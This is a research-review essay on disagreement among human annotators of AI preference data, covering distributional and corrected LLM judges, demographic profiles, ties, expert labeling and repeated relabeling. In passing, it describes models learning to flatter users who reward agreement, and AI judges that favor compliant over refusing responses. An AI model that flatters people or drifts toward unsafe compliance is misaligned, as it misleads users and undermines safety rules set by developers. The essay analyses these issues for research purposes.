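One way to tell noise from values is to check whether the disagreement follows groups. Random errors should be about equally common in every group. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into data, task and annotator factors, and separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model can learn. In a poll that Chua and colleagues cite, young Malaysians split 49% to 48% over whether to keep privileges for Bumiputera, a category that covers Malays and indigenous groups. Opinion differed by group. Among Malay respondents, 73% wanted to keep the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysian respondents favored equal treatment. The overall result alone could be mistaken for general indecision.

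The absence of a group pattern proves much less. The people who prefer the cautious response may share an experience of illness that the dataset doesn't record. Samples are also often too small. Researchers need about 95 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that one group splits 60/40 and another 40/60 on a single item. And a pattern doesn't prove that values are the cause, because a group may share a factual misconception or read an ambiguous sentence differently from other people.

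An inexpensive pilot study can test whether adding the missing context increases agreement among annotators, as a clearer codebook did for the coders in the study by Nakamura and colleagues.

Added instructions can create agreement instead of revealing it. Kraus and Kroll recount how UCLA researchers sorted television shows by how violent they were and worked hard to make their coders consistent. The coders agreed closely, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Telling annotators that a nursing student wrote the cancer question produces agreement by adding a fact, while telling them to put honesty above comfort does so only by deciding the contested question for them.

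Context can also reveal that an apparent ambiguity involves a disagreement about values. Chua and colleagues give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another is 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Specifying the event would settle the date, but not which event the question should refer to when none is specified, and people in Sabah may have good reasons to answer that differently.

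Most splits probably have several causes. The percentages in the table from *Diverging Preferences* add up to about 160% for each dataset, so divided pairs had about 1.6 causes on average. Suppose a second round shows that six of the 40 people who chose the cautious response had clicked the wrong button. Ten more switch when they learn that the writer is a nursing student, and the 60 who chose the blunt response keep their answer. The remaining 24 are a minority judgment, but only for that version of the question. If the writer is a patient, the tests have to be repeated. It would have been wrong to call the original 60/40 split either noise or a conflict of values.

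### Should a model reflect disagreement or settle it?

Once developers have found a real minority judgment, they still have to decide what the model should do with it. One approach, *distributional pluralism*, is to match the model's answers to the spread of views in the population. Related proposals would have the model present the range of reasonable answers or let users steer it toward a perspective. Supporters argue that humanity has no single set of values, so a model that always gives one answer favors some values over others. Chua and colleagues add that once a valid view disappears from the training signal, later training may treat answers that express it as low-quality.

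In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) accept that people's values differ but reject matching those values as the main goal. They want every model to meet a fixed minimum standard. Under that standard, a model aims for competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, but must stay factually accurate, honest and lawful. Models could vary widely beyond that minimum.

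Their main argument is that people often approve of things they would reject on reflection. People say they want honest answers but tend to reward agreement more than correction, which teaches models to flatter them. Many people also hold false beliefs. The median respondent in rich countries underestimates how many of the world's children are vaccinated, so a model that reflected public opinion on that question would be wrong. In places where bribery is normal, a model that matched local preferences might help arrange bribes.

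A pluralist can accept most of these examples, since few people want a model to copy factual errors, and Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that leading pluralists already recognize some limits. The harder objection is about who sets the floor and what its words mean. The PRISM respondents disagreed about truthfulness and about how strict guardrails should be. Kazeev and Phan respond by tying the floor to outside checks, such as forecasting scores for accuracy and tests of whether a model's stated confidence matches its internal probabilities.

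That answer works well for accuracy but less well for the cancer question. Kazeev and Phan's definition of honesty rules out answers that are strategically incomplete to win approval, but they also let a model choose, as an honest clinician can, how to frame information, what to emphasize and when to reveal it. The floor forbids a false survival figure, but two people who accept it could still disagree about whether leaving the figure out is considerate timing or a strategic omission, so the 60/40 split remains unresolved.

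Another option is for the affected groups to negotiate the standards. Kazeev and Phan object that if some groups hold values that violate the floor, negotiation may lead the parties to endorse those values. But someone still has to set a floor that isn't negotiated, and people who disagree with that person can ask why they had no say.

The argument for settling a disagreement is strongest when the minority answer could harm other people. Suppose 10% of annotators think a model should provide instructions for something dangerous, and the model reflects this by complying 10% of the time. Anyone who asks ten times then has a 65% chance of getting the instructions (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Answering proportionally would in effect apply the most permissive policy to anyone willing to keep asking. Giving some blunt and some cautious answers about a prognosis doesn't create this problem, because those answers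 mainly affect the person who asked.

A fixed safety rule for the model's answers does not require a single label in the data, though. Zhang and colleagues describe developers who might have a model refuse whenever any users think it should. If 80 of 100 annotators would comply with a request and 20 would refuse, the developers need to know about the 20 to apply that rule, but an argmax label records only "comply".

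An AI judge may also decide such cases against the developers' rule. Zhang and colleagues found that in divided pairs where one response complied and the other refused, the judge favored the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. They also examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests that an AI judge scores. In the 21 that involved a choice between complying and refusing, the judge preferred the compliant response every time. Training on verdicts like these would settle the disagreement in favor of compliance without anyone having decided that compliance was right. Developers therefore need the minority votes as much for enforcing a strict safety floor as for building a model that reflects minority views.

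## Judges and datasets that keep disagreement

To carry minority votes through a relabeling round, developers need a judge that can reproduce them and a dataset that has room for them. Researchers have tried four kinds of judge:

| Judge | Input | Training target | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-predicting | An item | The share of annotators who chose each label | A probability for each label |
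| Corrected | An item and the judge's own probabilities or internal state | The same shares, or the individual votes behind them | Adjusted probabilities from a judge whose weights don't change |
| Group-conditioned | An item and a demographic profile | Usually none, because the profile only changes the prompt | A probability for each label within that group |
| Annotator-conditioned | An item and information about one annotator | That person's labels | That person's likely label |

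### Training on the whole distribution

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLM judges on the share of annotators who chose each label instead of the majority vote. They trained the model to reduce the KL divergence between its label probabilities and the human shares. Their paper, *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, appeared at NeurIPS as *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*.

They added a smaller term that rewards the majority label, to keep training stable. Because a handful of votes gives only a rough estimate of the true split, they also used *adversarial training*. Before each update, they shifted the shares of human votes, within a fixed limit, in the direction that made the model's prediction fit them worst. This trains the model to predict well for any split near the recorded one.

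These are the KL divergences for the Qwen2.5 7B model, where lower is better:

| Dataset | No training | Majority label | Label distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 2.08 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| MNLI (same task, more varied text) | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| SummEval (ratings of news summaries) | 4.94 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| MT-Bench (choices between chatbot responses) | 3.36 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

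Accuracy hardly differed between the two kinds of training. On SNLI it was 92.6% with majority labels and 93.0% with distributions.

MT-Bench is the closest of the four to preference labeling, and it showed the smallest improvement over majority labels. With vote shares but no adversarial step, the divergence was 0.831, almost the same as with majority labels. This is probably because some pairs had only one vote, which makes the distribution identical to the majority label.

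The loss term for the majority label, which had 20% of the weight in the best setting, also shifts the target toward the majority answer. For an item on which human labels split 60/40, the combined loss without the adversarial step is lowest when the judge assigns the majority answer a probability of 68% (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 100%). The adversarial step can offset this shift because it moves the human shares away from the model's current prediction. Neither KL divergence nor accuracy shows whether the trained judges still leaned toward the majority.

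### Correcting a judge without retraining it

Another approach takes less computation because it leaves the judge's weights unchanged. Developers can adjust the judge's probabilities afterward, for example by raising the temperature or fitting a formula that maps them to the shares of people who chose each label. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, compared such adjustments with a method that changes the judge's internal state. A small trained component takes that state at one layer, along with the judge's initial probabilities, and adds a correction to the state. The remaining layers then turn the corrected state into new probabilities. The component is trained on individual votes, with a scoring rule whose average is best when the probabilities match the voters' shares.

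The researchers measured *Jensen–Shannon distance*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 0.83 for distributions with no label in common. These are the averages over 14 benchmarks for Qwen2.5 7B:

| Method | Distance from human ratings |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | 0.565 |
| Temperature adjustment | 0.476 |
| Best adjustment of the probabilities | 0.377 |
| Correction inside the model | 0.352 |
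| Fine-tuning on distributions, as in Chen and colleagues | 0.338 |

Adjusting the probabilities achieved about four fifths of the improvement from fine-tuning. The internal correction came even closer to matching fine-tuning, with about 1/88 as many trained parameters.

The remaining distances are large. The most reliable benchmark is ChaosNLI, in which 100 people labeled each pair of sentences. The internal correction reduced the distance there from 0.371 to 0.198. On an item where people split 60/40, that is equivalent to a judge splitting 99/1 before correction and 85/15 after. The largest remaining distance, 0.546, was on preferences about code. On benchmarks other than ChaosNLI, some of the distance may come from having few raters. With three raters per item, even a judge that matched a 60/40 split exactly would average a distance of about 0.20.

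The method needs access to the model's internals, so it can't be used with judges available only through a company's interface. It also needs human ratings for each criterion. Corrections learned on one benchmark transferred poorly to others, and some made accurate predictions worse.

For judges available only through an interface, *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) proposes a statistical model that adjusts the ratings instead. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) tested three such adjustments on four models, and even the best result fell well short of a fine-tuned model's. Mukherjee and colleagues found that rescaling a judge's scores was unreliable with fewer than about 40 human-rated items.

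### Keeping each annotator's label

An *annotator-level dataset* stores each label with an identifier for the annotator who gave it. Developers can then check whether the same people are in the minority on every item. If the dataset also records demographics, they can calculate a separate label distribution for each group.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition built on four datasets that keep annotators' disagreements. Entrants predicted the distribution of labels for each item in one task and individual annotators' labels in the other. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, put labeled examples in a language model's prompt and had it predict individual annotators' labels. Pooling these predictions gave competitive results on the distribution task.

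Pooling predictions of each annotator's most likely label preserves disagreement between annotators but discards each annotator's own wavering. Suppose 60 people firmly prefer "blunt" on the cancer question and 40 firmly prefer "cautious". Accurate predictions would split 60/40. If all 100 instead waver and choose "blunt" six times in ten, the predictions would split 100/0. Developers often want this behavior. But a model that can't tell the annotators apart would predict "blunt" for everyone in the first case too, losing the minority judgment.

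These datasets are usually sparse. For *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) used a dataset that records annotators' gender, age, race and education. After filtering, it had 43,402 ratings of 7,210 texts, or about six per text. Dividing six ratings among several groups leaves very few for each, so the researchers never combined more than two attributes.

### Do demographic profiles produce stereotypes?

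Occhipinti and colleagues used this collection to test group-conditioned judges. They asked 23 open models to rate texts for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness on a five-point scale, with and without a demographic profile in the prompt. They then scored from 0 to 1 how closely each model's probabilities matched the ratings of the group in the profile, with a larger penalty for ratings further apart on the scale.

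Without a profile, the models most closely matched White and college-educated annotators. The average gap between their match with White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for tuned ones. Brown and colleagues had found no consistent difference by race, but they compared single labels from three models rather than distributions.

Adding a profile had little average effect on the tuned models because opposite shifts canceled out. Profiles moved the judges toward majority groups and away from the minority groups they were supposed to represent. The harm was greatest on offensiveness, where combining two attributes made it worse. The harm appeared in tuned models but not in their base versions, so instruction tuning may be a cause.

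Giving a model a rater's profile can concentrate its predictions on one opinion even when the group is divided. In one example, four women rated a Reddit comment about laws on women's bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. When Llama 70B was given a woman's profile, it assigned a probability of 84% to "not offensive at all". Its score still rose slightly, from about 0.64 without the profile to 0.67, so even a score based on distributions can improve while the predicted spread within a group shrinks.

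A dataset labeled this way would appear to include a minority group while misrepresenting its views. Developers also can't apply the same correction to every judge. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that different models most resembled different groups. One small Llama model was closer to men aged 30 to 50 from the Indian cultural sphere, and a small Qwen model to men aged 18 to 30 from Arab cultures.

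### Ties and several acceptable answers

The available labels also determine how much disagreement a dataset can record. In MT-Bench, people can call two responses a tie. In the flexible group described earlier, 40 people accept only the blunt response, 20 accept only the cautious one and 40 accept either. A forced choice records 60 votes for "blunt" and 40 for "cautious", while a format with ties records 40 votes for "blunt", 20 for "cautious" and 40 ties.

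Training can discard the extra information that ties provide. If the developers count each tie as half a vote for each response, the split returns to 60/40. Chen and colleagues avoided this by keeping "tie" as a third label with its own probability. They used three labels throughout, so their results do not show how much the tie option adds.

A tie can mean that both responses are good, that both are bad or that the annotator couldn't decide. Asking people to mark every acceptable response is clearer. A judge trained on such data would estimate the share of people who accept each response, and the shares could add up to more than 100%. But the judge might recognize only one kind of good answer. *PolyAlign* (2026) suggests that general-purpose judges may favor responses that resemble a single reference or a familiar assistant style, even when others are valid. In its tests, a Llama judge and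 a Qwen judge gave sharply different assessments of a training method designed to preserve variation.

### Experiments on pluralistic alignment

Ali and colleagues tested how the choice of labels affects the model trained on them. Participants rated responses to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". About three people rated each of the 1,761 prompt–response pairs, and their ratings differed on 85% of the pairs. The researchers fine-tuned seven open models with DPO on different versions of the toxicity ratings. GPT-4o mini then scored the toxicity of the models' new responses from 0 to 1.

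| What varied | Version | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Five points | −0.242 |
| | Three points | −0.225 |
| | Two points, neutral ratings dropped | −0.198 |
| Handling of disagreement | Every rating kept | −0.242 |
| | Average rating | −0.229 |
| | Majority vote | −0.158 |
| | One rater chosen at random | −0.146 |
| | Unanimous pairs only | −0.039 |

The five-point scale reduced toxicity by 22% more than the two-point one. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging the original ratings. Dropping neutral ratings also left less training data, so scale length may not explain the whole difference.

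Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. But averaging the ratings worked almost as well as keeping them all, which complicates that conclusion because an average, like a majority vote, stores one number per pair and doesn't record whether people were divided.

Noise is another possible explanation. When three people choose among five ratings, they can easily pick three different ones, and the researchers broke such ties at random. In those cases the "majority" rating was one person's opinion, which may be why majority voting did little better than picking a single rater. Averaging the three ratings cancels some of the individual errors.

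The poor result for unanimous pairs is also hard to interpret. Only about 260 pairs can have been unanimous, roughly a seventh of the total, so the model trained on them had much less data. Training a model on 260 randomly chosen pairs would show how much of the poor result comes from the smaller dataset.

Models trained on different groups' ratings behaved differently. Those trained on women's ratings gave responses that scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than for those trained on conservatives', and 0.046 higher for models trained on White participants' ratings than for those trained on Black participants'. These effects are small but held across the seven models, so a group's judgments can persist through at least one round of training.

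An AI judge assigned these scores. Two human experts agreed with it 85% of the time on 50 responses, but a lower score for emotional awareness could also mean that the model's learned concept of it differed from the judge's.

The researchers also compared DPO with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and trains the model toward those with above-average rewards. When each method trained models for both low toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, while GRPO lowered toxicity by 0.020 and raised emotional awareness by 0.029. DPO changed the models more, but the experiment did not measure whether either method preserved the raters' disagreement.

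### When one expert settles every uncertain item

Developers can save money by having a judge label most items and sending an expert the ones it is most uncertain about, usually measured by the entropy of its probabilities. This selects contested items even when the judge's probabilities exactly match how people split on them. In the earlier test set of 1,000 items, such a judge would be most uncertain about the 100 divided ones.

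If one expert's labels replace the judge's probabilities for those 100 items, no disagreement remains in the dataset. An expert who always puts honesty first would also give the same answer to every item like the cancer question. Using a different expert for each item would keep the overall split close to 60/40, but each item would still have only one label.

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) separates two reasons an LLM judge may be uncertain. People may disagree, which extra labels won't change, or the judge may not know how their opinions are divided, which extra labels can fix.

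Lail's method counts the judge's prediction as a certain number of human votes. A regression on existing labels estimates that number, called the *trust*. If the judge predicts 60/40 on the cancer question and its prediction is worth five votes, it counts as three votes for "blunt" and two for "cautious". An expert's verdict then adds one vote without erasing the others. A verdict of "cautious" makes it three votes each, or 50/50, and a verdict of "blunt" makes it four to two, or 67/33.

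The entropy of the resulting estimate then splits exactly into two parts:

total uncertainty = expected disagreement among people + ignorance about their split

This calculation for the cancer question shows why the total is a poor guide:

| Evidence for a 60/40 split | Total | Disagreement | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's prediction, worth five votes | 0.97 bits | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| The same prediction and 100 human votes | 0.97 bits | 0.96 | 0.007 |

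Ranking by total uncertainty treats the two cases alike. Ranking by ignorance sends only the first for more labels.

Lail tested the method on 500 three-sided dice, using rolls in place of annotators' labels. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, predicted each die's results from a written description. The true odds were known, so Lail could check the method's estimates of both ignorance and disagreement. The estimate of ignorance correlated at 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with the true spread. The estimate of disagreement correlated at 0.45 with the spread and −0.12 with the error. The judge's stated confidence was useless for choosing items, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 15 when it nearly revealed the answer.

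The second test used human labels from ChaosNLI and sent a tenth of the items for another label. Ranking items by ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 for total uncertainty. But choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3, which was not significantly worse. The judge's predictions were about equally trustworthy on every item, so the ranking mostly followed the number of labels. Only the dice test therefore supports using the full method, and developers could start with the simpler rule.

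### The cost and age of a distribution

Estimating how people split on an item takes many votes. With only five annotators, the standard error on a 60/40 item is 22 percentage points. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, notes that even well-funded projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of preference judgments. At 100 votes per item, 300,000 judgments would cover only 3,000 items, and estimating the split separately for several groups would reduce that number further.

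Training a judge takes fewer votes per item than measuring how people split on that item, because the judge can learn from one or two votes on each of many similar items. Its predictions can then supplement a small set of human labels. In Lail's test on ChaosNLI, each prediction was worth about five votes. Lyu and colleagues combined their corrected judge with human labels for 10% of the items in two datasets, and their estimates of the overall average were as precise as they would have been with 38% to 39% more human labels. This is useful for monitoring a whole dataset, but it does not establish the split on any one item.

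A stored distribution also describes the people who answered on a particular date. Gârbacea argues that fixed datasets can't follow preferences that change with a person's expertise, urgency or situation, but doesn't measure how fast opinions in real preference data go out of date. Gârbacea proposes that models learn each user's preferences. That could help minority users get the answers they want, but it wouldn't give a judge the split of opinion across a whole population.

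Developers could check for change by repeating part of the survey. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% on one item, they would need about 385 people in each survey. If 200 items all shifted by that amount in the same direction, roughly two people per item in each survey would be enough. Developers should keep the new labels alongside the old ones, with dates, because the models themselves may have changed people's answers.

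### More than one round

None of these researchers repeatedly trained new judges on the output of earlier ones. Ali and colleagues trained models once on human ratings. Chen, Lyu and their colleagues trained or corrected judges but did not use the resulting labels to train another generation.

*The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) comes closest to a relabeling round, though its experiment too was a single round. A language model labeled hateful and abusive text while playing different personas, and the researchers trained models of individual annotators on those labels, then compared them with models trained on human labels. The best scores generally came from labels generated at temperatures between 0 and 0.1. A persona almost always repeats its answer at these temperatures, so nearly all the disagreement had to come from differences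 between personas.

Repeated training could turn a small error into a large one. If developers used the loss from Chen and colleagues without the adversarial step, and trained each new judge on the previous judge's probabilities, the 20% weight on the majority label would remove a fifth of the cautious share every round. Relabeling a fifth of the data with argmax labels each round would shrink the share at the same rate.

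Training every new judge on the original annotators' votes would keep the share at 32%, its level after the first round, because the error would not compound from one round to the next. The language model trained on those labels would still need an objective such as preference matching to avoid narrowing the split again.
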